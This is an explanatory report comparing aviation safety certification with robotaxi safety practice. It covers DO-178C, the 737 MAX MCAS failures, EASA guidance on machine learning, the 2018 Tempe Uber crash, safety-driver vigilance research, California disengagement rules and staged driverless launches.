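A programming error causes trouble every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, so it has no failure rate in the way a motor does, and an identical backup computer will have the same problem. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process has to be stricter where an error could do more harm.

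Three documents describe most of this work. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761A describes safety analysis methods such as fault trees, and DO-178C covers software. They are voluntary, but the FAA accepts this family of standards as a way to comply, so a manufacturer that used another method would have to persuade the FAA that it was as good. SAE International is still explaining how to use ARP4754B, most recently in its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

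DO-178C sorts software into levels from A to E, with Level A for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure. Developers of Level A software must trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can show this for all ten. This method cannot reveal errors in the requirements themselves.

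Aviation's process for certifying software suits neural networks badly. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests can exercise every line of it. The network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, often millions of them, and no engineer can trace each one to a requirement.

Dissimilar redundancy offers some protection against errors that survive development. On the Boeing 777, electronics carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. Each of the three primary flight computers has three processing lanes, which use different makes of processor and different compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions). A flaw in one processor design should therefore disable only one lane in each computer. If all three computers fail, simpler electronics can pass the pilots' commands on directly, and cables provide a limited mechanical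 backup.

Boeing originally wanted three teams to write the flight software separately. The teams asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing decided they were no longer independent and went back to a single set of source code. A robotaxi maker that buys a backup driving program from a second supplier could easily have the same problem, because both programs might repeat a mistake in the specification.

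The 777 also shows how software can undo redundancy in the hardware. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up and climbed sharply after leaving Perth. One of the accelerometers in its motion-sensing unit had failed in 2001, and the unit had not been using it. When a second accelerometer failed, a software error caused the unit to start using the first one again. The crew disconnected the autopilot and landed safely.

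### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

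The rule against single failures did not apply here because it covers only catastrophic failure conditions, and Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". That classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the other cockpit alarms that a failed sensor's false reading would trigger. In the accidents, the crews faced a vibrating control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude warnings at the same time.

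A second sensor would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Boeing also needed better evidence for its assumption about the pilots, because that assumption made a single sensor acceptable on paper. Similarly, the hazard in the last section's steering example drops from ASIL D to ASIL B if the driver is assumed to be attentive.

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It can also act only once each time the angle gets too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it. Switching off is safe because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but a driverless car has no driver to take over.

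The FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on pilot response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law. Manufacturers that rely on a crew action should check that the warning appears, that crews will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew makes a mistake. But the FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of a crew error, so this part of the analysis still depends on judgement and tests with people.

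### What "ODD" means in aviation

The term ODD has entered aviation through machine learning. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be hard to describe fully with requirements derived from those for the whole aircraft. Developers therefore need another way to specify what the system must handle, and an obvious option is to define the range of data it should learn from.

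In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works, and "ODD" only for the conditions in which the part containing the machine learning works. SAE's single term, ODD, covers a complete driving feature, so it is closer to EASA's operational domain.

The operational domain of a landing system that finds the runway with a camera might include the permitted visibility, time of day and angle of approach. The ODD of the neural network would cover those conditions and also properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It could be narrower than the operational domain if the network worked only by day and something else handled night landings. In exceptional cases it could be wider. For example, developers might train the network on approaches of 2 to 5 degrees, even though the aircraft will only fly at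 3 to 4 degrees, because this improves the network's performance near the limits.

The two kinds of ODD also have different uses. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast aviation's approach with the scenario-based one for self-driving cars. Under EASA's guidance, developers use the ODD to decide what training and test data to collect. They should also require the system to monitor its ODD while operating, which ISO 34503 leaves out, and to detect inputs unlike its training data. Such a detector might react to a lorry carrying traffic lights even if nobody had listed that case, but no detector will catch every unfamiliar input.

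EASA gives developers little guidance on documenting an ODD, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes a table format. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, based a similar format on ISO 34503, a car industry standard.

None of this is binding law yet. The 2024 paper covers only AI that assists people or works under their supervision, and only models that stop learning before approval. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue of the paper that extends to "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A robotaxi would fall into that category. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence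 Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and the European aviation body EUROCAE, are writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee formed in 2019. It is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their briefing at an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard was still in development when EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) came out that month, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a later target of 31 December 2026.

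The FAA published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that developers have finished training from AI that keeps learning in service, and the FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses. It does not give manufacturers a method for certifying a neural network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Aviation therefore has no finished method that a robotaxi company could copy for its perception software.

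### Test flights and test drives

A new aircraft flies before final approval, much as a robotaxi drives before it has a deployment permit. In the United States, a manufacturer can get an experimental certificate to fly the aircraft for research or to show that the design meets the rules. The manufacturer may not carry paying passengers on these flights. California similarly bans companies from charging for rides in test vehicles.

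Flight tests have to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. A robotaxi company can start testing on a closed course, but it eventually has to use public roads to learn how the car deals with real cyclists and double-parked vans. The people around a test car therefore bear more of the risk than the people beneath a test aircraft.

Test pilots and safety drivers also do different work. Test pilots stall the aircraft and switch off engines according to a plan, usually with enough height to recover. A safety driver spends most of the day supervising the vehicle in ordinary traffic, and may have a second or two to correct an unexpected mistake.

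Aircraft manufacturers depend on analysis rather than test hours for the rarest failures. US rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, and 150 hours for others. The 50,000 test miles California requires of automated vehicles would take about 1,700 hours at 30 mph. All of these are far below the billion hours in which a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour might happen once.

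### Comparing 10⁻⁹ with road deaths

About 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled on US roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At 30 mph, 100 million miles take 3.33 million hours:

1.10 ÷ 3,330,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour

FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which works out to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

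The 2025 figure is 330 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but it would be wrong to conclude that aircraft are 330 times safer.

| | Road deaths | Aviation's 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Each person killed | Each occurrence of one catastrophic failure condition |
| Causes included | All, including drink, speeding and other drivers | The aircraft's own systems |
| How people get the number | Counting deaths afterwards | Calculating before approval |
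| Rate for all conditions together | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷, if there are 100 conditions |

With 100 failure conditions, the gap shrinks from a factor of 330 to about 3. The comparison is still between individual deaths and accidents that might each kill 150 people. It also depends on the assumed speed, because the same death rate per mile gives twice as many deaths per hour at 60 mph as at 30 mph.

Fleet size causes another problem. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 10 hours a day for 30 years, or about 110 million hours in total. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has roughly an 11% chance of happening, so it is fair to describe it as "not expected in the life of the type". One million robotaxis driving 15 hours a day would cover 5.5 billion hours a year, and the same failure would happen five or six times a year. To match the aircraft's 11% chance over ten years, the makers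 would need a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹² per hour, which nobody could support with evidence.

### Should cars follow aviation's method?

The case for doing so rests mainly on the rules that accompany the number. A regulator could require that no single failure, or group of failures with a shared cause, leaves a driverless car unable to stop safely. It could also limit how long a backup may go untested, and require makers to analyse driving in fog separately instead of averaging it with driving in sunshine. Engineers know how to do all of this, and none of it requires a way to certify neural networks.

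Requiring an aircraft's level of redundancy in automated cars would add cost for little benefit, because a car can usually stop within seconds or minutes, while an airliner over the ocean may have to fly for three hours on one engine. If a robotaxi needs its backup for only two minutes, the chance of an independent second failure in that time is 90 times smaller than over three hours at the same failure rate. The extra redundancy is more useful in places such as long tunnels, where stopping is itself dangerous.

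Aviation's approach to software changes is harder to apply to robotaxis, because a company may want to update its software every few weeks. The FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. A similar assessment still seems worthwhile for robotaxis, since a small change to how a car responds after a collision could matter a great deal. But requiring a full aircraft-style approval for each release would delay fixes for known faults.

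Delay leads to avoidable deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. If Waymo's reported crash record is roughly right, a process that kept its cars off the road for several more years would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. This argument is much weaker for a company without such a record, and it doesn't justify skipping inexpensive checks for shared failures.

The most serious objection to applying this approach to cars is that aviation's failure analysis deals best with parts that break. Airliners fly with trained pilots and air traffic control, and their systems rarely need to predict what a pedestrian will do. A robotaxi with perfect brakes can still misinterpret what is happening around it, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco, and a rule against single hardware failures would not have prevented that error.

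## Safety drivers: selection, training and the limits of attention

While a company tests on public roads, the safety driver is its main protection against misjudgements like these. That protection depends on the driver paying close attention to a vehicle that usually needs no intervention.

### What a safety driver does

Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance on safety drivers (AVSC, 2019), a manager starts each shift by briefing the crew on software changes since their last trip, the system's known weaknesses, the route and the weather. The crew then checks the tyres, lights and sensors before the vehicle moves.

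On the road, the driver has to monitor both the traffic and the ADS. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the routine at Uber, which was then developing automated cars. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and their foot above the brake pedal. They could take control by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing a red knob on the centre console. After a takeover, two icons appeared on a tablet for ten seconds so that the operator could record whether the situation had been hazardous. Operators also used the tablet to note unusual events, such as a stopped school bus.

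After the shift, AVSC recommends that the crew go over the trip with the engineers and document every unplanned intervention.

The hardest part is deciding when to intervene. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian step into the road brakes. A safety driver also has to judge whether the ADS has detected the pedestrian, and often the only clue is that the car has not started to slow down. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs

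20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 7) = 30 + 28.6 ≈ 59 m

That is just enough. A safety driver who waits one more second to see whether the ADS will brake has only 10 metres left when the brakes come on, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 36 mph. Taking over at the slightest doubt avoids this, but some of those takeovers will be unnecessary, and a hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers also learn less about what the ADS would have done when the driver takes over early.

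### Guidance on selection and training

The main voluntary standard is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), usually called J3018. The first version, from 2015, largely ignored backup drivers, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE paid more attention to them in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and in December 2020 it added material from AVSC's guidance.

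J3018 covers training, workload, test routes, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and what to do after an incident. It recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. It does not cover remote test drivers, because SAE International found too little was known about such testing to give even preliminary guidance.

Koopman thinks every company testing on public roads should follow J3018. But in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), he argues that the standard seems to be based on the assumption that training will make testing safe enough, and includes little on measuring whether safety drivers reduce the risk. He also wants the takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, the standard on electronic malfunctions, because an alert driver is no help if the car doesn't respond to the brake pedal.

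In AVSC's training, candidates first learn to handle the vehicle manually, including evasive manoeuvres, in a classroom and on a closed course. They then study the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor and practise with the ADS in staged scenarios. Trainers next use fault injection, deliberately creating a failure that the candidate has to handle. AVSC rules this out on public roads. Candidates supervise the ADS on public roads only after passing written and closed-course tests, at first with experienced staff.

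Under the guidance, companies should also select drivers for temperament. Candidates should be interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it, and should expect the system to fail.

Outside checks on these practices are also voluntary. According to an AVSC announcement, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of the developer Argo AI in 2021. In July 2026, SAE introduced a certificate for individual drivers that requires an examination by a certified examiner (SAE International, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, 2026). An examination can show that a driver handles a takeover well, but it is much weaker evidence that the driver will still be watching the road two hours into an uneventful shift.

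### California's test-driver rules

Some of these expectations are law in California. The state DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the April 2026 rules, sets conditions for the person in the driver's seat and requires that person to know the limits of the technology.

| | AVSC guidance (voluntary) | California's test-driver rules (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid licence and at least three years' experience | Valid licence for the previous three years |
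| Driving record | No serious moving violations in three years | No more than one violation point; no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone |
| Drink and drugs | Drug test at selection, random tests later | No conviction or licence suspension for drink- or drug-driving in ten years; a testing programme for drivers of heavy vehicles |
| Training | Classroom, closed course, then supervised road driving | ADS instruction, partly behind the wheel; defensive driving, including recovery from hazards |
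| Hours | Written limits; 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline | Federal or state limits for drivers of heavy vehicles only |
| Crew | At least two people in early testing | One person, in the driver's seat |
| Personal phones | Banned for the driver, and for the co-driver while the ADS is driving | Ordinary traffic law, which applies even when the ADS is driving |
| Attention monitoring | Recommended, with live warnings or regular reviews | No specific requirement |

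California also requires training to match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system. An early prototype may need a correction every few minutes, so its driver must react quickly and know its faults well. A later version may go for days without needing help, but its driver still has to stay alert.

The company has to send the DMV an outline of its course and enrol each driver in a programme that tracks changes to their driving record. It must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

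The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, lists three things for a test driver to monitor: the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the decisions of the ADS. These duties are sensible, but the rules are much more specific about a driver's past than about how a company should check that the driver is still paying attention.

### The Tempe crash

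On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe with one operator aboard. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and the ADS classified her as a vehicle. The car was doing 44 mph. |
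| 5.2 | The ADS reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The ADS classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She was an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The ADS planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The ADS predicted that a bicycle would be in its path and could no longer steer around it. It began to suppress braking. |
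| 0.2 | The suppression ended. The ADS sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The ADS detected the pedestrian for more than four seconds but failed to predict her path, mainly because it kept reclassifying her and discarded her movement history each time. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber did train its operators for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

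Uber had limited the ADS to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could rise by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the ADS took no evasive action for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. If it still could not avoid the crash within its limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had designed it this way because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently.

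The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the one-second delay, which attracted a lot of attention. Under those limits, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation suggests that even if the ADS had started braking at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

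The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start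 to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

### What Uber had changed, and who was held responsible

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people.

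Removing the second person gave the remaining one more to do and took away someone who might have spotted the hazard or objected to the phone. An inward-facing camera could have partly made up for this, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, mostly by checking the video after someone reported a possible problem. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

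Uber also lacked a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It had no safety division for its test programme and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

Better screening might have excluded the operator, but it probably would not have solved the problem. She had two speeding-related violations in the two years before Uber hired her, which Uber's criteria allowed but California's limit of one violation point probably would not have. She had also completed three weeks of training, driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode and won a performance award. The NTSB found that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor.

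The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to bring criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

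### Experiments on vigilance and takeover

Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which observers watched for two hours as a pointer moved around a blank dial, one step per second. They had to report the occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

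In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how people supervise automation. In a simple flight simulation, 24 volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults.

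The last result suggests that people supervise much better when they have nothing else to do, which is encouraging for safety drivers and a reason not to ask them to tag events on a tablet. But the faults in these experiments came several times an hour, whereas a safety driver may wait days for a serious one.

Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested drivers in real cars on a track. After about half an hour of apparently flawless automated driving, the car approached a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag and did not respond. The researchers had told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car, and had reminded some of them to keep their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object, most of them while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

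Other experiments measure how long people need to take over after a warning. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while reading, and asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average when they had been reading. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of which involved more urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

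These averages make the safety driver's position look better than it is, because participants in the experiments received an alert. In Tempe the only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. However, most participants were ordinary drivers. Trained professionals may well do better, but there is much less published evidence about them.

### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

People pay less attention to a system that seldom fails, so improving the ADS can make its supervisor less effective. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency" and notes that operators are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. AVSC's guidance gives the same warning.

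The following figures are invented, but they show how the two effects combine.

| Stage of the ADS | Needs help once every | Supervisor misses | Unhandled mistake once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 miles |
| Middle | 1,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 5,000 miles |
| Late | 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

The middle system needs help 100 times less often than the early one, but people near the car face twice the risk. By the late stage, the ADS is good enough that the supervisor's lapses matter much less. The middle stage is worse only if the supervisor's attention declines faster than the software improves, which may not be true of every programme. A company could check this against its own records of late and missed interventions.

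Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) sets three conditions for supervised testing. The supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time, the supervisor must be able to handle the failure, and the system's pattern of failures must suit human supervision. The third condition is easy to neglect because it concerns the software. A driver has a chance to correct a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but not one that suddenly swerves after 5,000 perfect miles. Koopman and Osyk therefore want a company's safety argument to consider the expected failures together with how well people actually cope with them.

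### Which remedies are likely to work

Regular breaks help with fatigue, but the Tempe operator had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes, so a break every two hours would have made no difference. Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour, which also suggests that AVSC's baseline is lenient on employers. After the crash, Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift and required a break after two.

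A camera that watches the driver's eyes looks more promising. The system Uber fitted after the Tempe crash sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. The operator in that crash looked away for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes before impact, so live monitoring would very likely have exposed the problem earlier in the trip or on an earlier shift. Monitoring would not help much with drivers like those in Victor's experiment, who hit the obstacle despite looking straight at it.

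Fault injection teaches safety drivers to expect failures. Parasuraman's results suggest that people who regularly see the automation fail watch it more closely. Since nobody should deliberately impair an automated driving system in live traffic, companies can run this training only on closed courses and in simulators. The effect probably fades between sessions, so frequent short refreshers seem better than one long course.

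The case for a second person is strong, but AVSC recommends two-person crews for early testing, when the ADS makes frequent mistakes and the driver has plenty of reasons to stay alert. If complacency grows as the system improves, the second person may be more useful later. Two people can also become complacent together or distract each other, so adding a second person reduces the risk by less than multiplying their individual chances of missing a hazard would suggest. Uber went back to two people after the crash and made the person in the passenger seat responsible for the tablet.

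Some of the best remedies do not depend on the driver's attention. Uber solved the radar conflict and left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving. It also stopped suppressing its own braking and reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the safety driver in the earlier example, who waits a second for the ADS to act, stops in about 37 metres instead of hitting the pedestrian 60 metres away. But low speeds limit what a company can learn, and it eventually has to test at the speeds it plans to use.

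### What disengagement counts measured

For years, California required companies to report their "disengagements" during testing. The old rule, as AVSC quotes it, covered cases where the ADS detected a failure and switched off, or where the test driver had to take over immediately for safe operation. News outlets divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the results.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. It reports 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. The second tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can. It reports 10, or one every 10,000 miles. The second company drives ten times as many miles per disengagement, although its software may be worse and its testing more dangerous.

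Companies also had to decide which takeovers were "required" for safety. One company might count every cautious intervention, while another might exclude an intervention after replaying the event in a simulator and concluding that the car would have driven safely without it. The ranking could also make testing less safe if a company seeking a better figure discouraged its drivers from intervening.

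Inside a company, an engineer could learn something about a software update by comparing the counts before and after it, provided the route, drivers and instructions stayed the same.

California's DMV dropped disengagement reports in its 2026 rules because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It now requires a report when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction, in the automated driving system (ADS) or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. Companies had asked for this measure, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. They must also submit operational data monthly or quarterly, and the DMV can request details of particular incidents.

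The new measure should remove a lot of noise, but it may also remove some of the most useful cases. In Tempe, the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it misclassified what it detected. If an attentive operator had braked in time, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover, because safe operation required it. Whether the new rule would cover it depends on whether a wrong classification by working equipment counts as a "malfunction". The definition includes situations in which the performance of the ADS is "degraded", so the DMV could read it broadly. A company that preferred to report less could argue for a narrower reading.

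### Crashes in supervised testing, and the question of blame

Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. Passing pedestrians vandalised two stopped cars. The test car hit something in only two cases. In one, it struck a bent bollard, and in the other, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

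Other drivers were not necessarily to blame for all 25 rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes without an obvious reason is likely to get hit from behind. The record was also far too short to show much about deaths. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.006. A programme ten times as dangerous as ordinary driving would probably still have had none. For the same reason, one death cannot establish how dangerous the programme was.

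*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a commentator's essay defending the use of safety drivers, concedes that testing puts the public at risk and argues that the question is how much to tolerate. It compares test cars with teenage learners, whom society allows on the road with an adult beside them. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands zero risk. It works less well for a mature test system, because a learner's frequent mistakes keep the adult alert and a mature system makes few.

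Critics also argue that when a company gives a safety driver a nearly impossible job, it gains someone to blame as well as a backup. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The Tempe case supports both sides to some extent. The operator, the only person convicted, watched a television show while responsible for the car. She knew this was against the rules, and most safety drivers don't do it. But Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, suppressed emergency braking in its own system, removed the second person from the car and seldom checked the video of its operators, even though research showed that people supervise automation poorly.

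Blaming the operator alone would also do little to prevent the next crash, since another company could repeat all of Uber's decisions with a different operator. The criticism supports treating the safety driver's attention as a component with a failure rate, which the company has to measure and back up like any other. It does not justify testing immature software with nobody at the wheel, which would have left Herzberg no safer.

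## Taking the driver out: staged release and remote support

Removing the safety driver leaves no one aboard who can steer and brake. Developers usually do this in stages, first running the cars empty, then carrying employees, and then carrying the public. They also keep staff in an office whom the car can contact for help.

### The usual order

Uber is preparing a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area with Nuro, which develops the driving system, and the electric-car maker Lucid. The companies began testing with a driver behind the wheel in December 2025 and got a California permit for driverless testing in May 2026, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Uber's employees will ride next, and the public launch should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

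Driverless tests began on 24 November 2026 in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. De Boer reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* that the permit covers day and night driving across Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. The companies are therefore starting in only part of the permitted area.

Nuro prepared with road tests, large-scale simulation and tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, where empty cars had to respond to pedestrians crossing and vehicles that ignored right of way. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) also reports that the public launch was postponed from late 2026 because Nuro wanted to refine the product and obtain its last permits.

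This stage uses more than 100 cars, which have newer hardware and software than the ones Nuro tested with drivers. Some of the supervised miles were therefore driven with an older system, and Nuro has to work out which results still apply. Evidence on how the software predicts pedestrians' movements might, but a test of a sensor that Nuro has since replaced would not.

Employee rides add passengers who open doors at the wrong moment, leave bags behind or want to get out early. The company can brief its employees on the risks and ask them for detailed reports.

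Motional, a Hyundai-backed developer, let the public ride sooner. Uber customers in Las Vegas could ride in its cars from March 2026, with a human supervisor behind the wheel. On 2 December the companies announced driverless rides, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. A customer who requests an ordinary Uber may now get a driverless Hyundai Ioniq 5, but can choose a human driver instead. The cars serve downtown, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas.

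The sequence of Motional's stages let it learn how strangers behave in the car while a supervisor could still take over. But nine months of such rides mean little unless we know how often the supervisors had to step in.

### Tesla's monitors and Aurora's observer

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 to influencers and a few selected customers, with a safety operator in the front passenger seat. It tested cars without the operator in December 2025 and began offering rides without one in January 2026. At first only a few cars ran without operators, and the rest of the fleet kept them, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*.

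A person monitoring the car from the passenger seat has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so they can do less than a safety driver if the car suddenly makes a mistake. They would not count as a test driver under the California DMV's rules, so a car with only a passenger-seat monitor would need a driverless permit.

Early riders also noticed a second car following the robotaxis. Tesla may have moved the monitors there, but nobody had officially confirmed what the car was for, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. A monitor in a following car can't press the robotaxi's brake pedal to prevent a crash, though they can help afterward.

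After slow progress, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026, Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In November Tesla announced rides in Dallas in its purpose-built Cybercab, which already ran in Austin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxis* (2026). A company in Motional's or Nuro's position could put safety drivers back in its cars if it found a serious fault, but Tesla can't easily do that with a Cybercab, which lacks the usual steering wheel.

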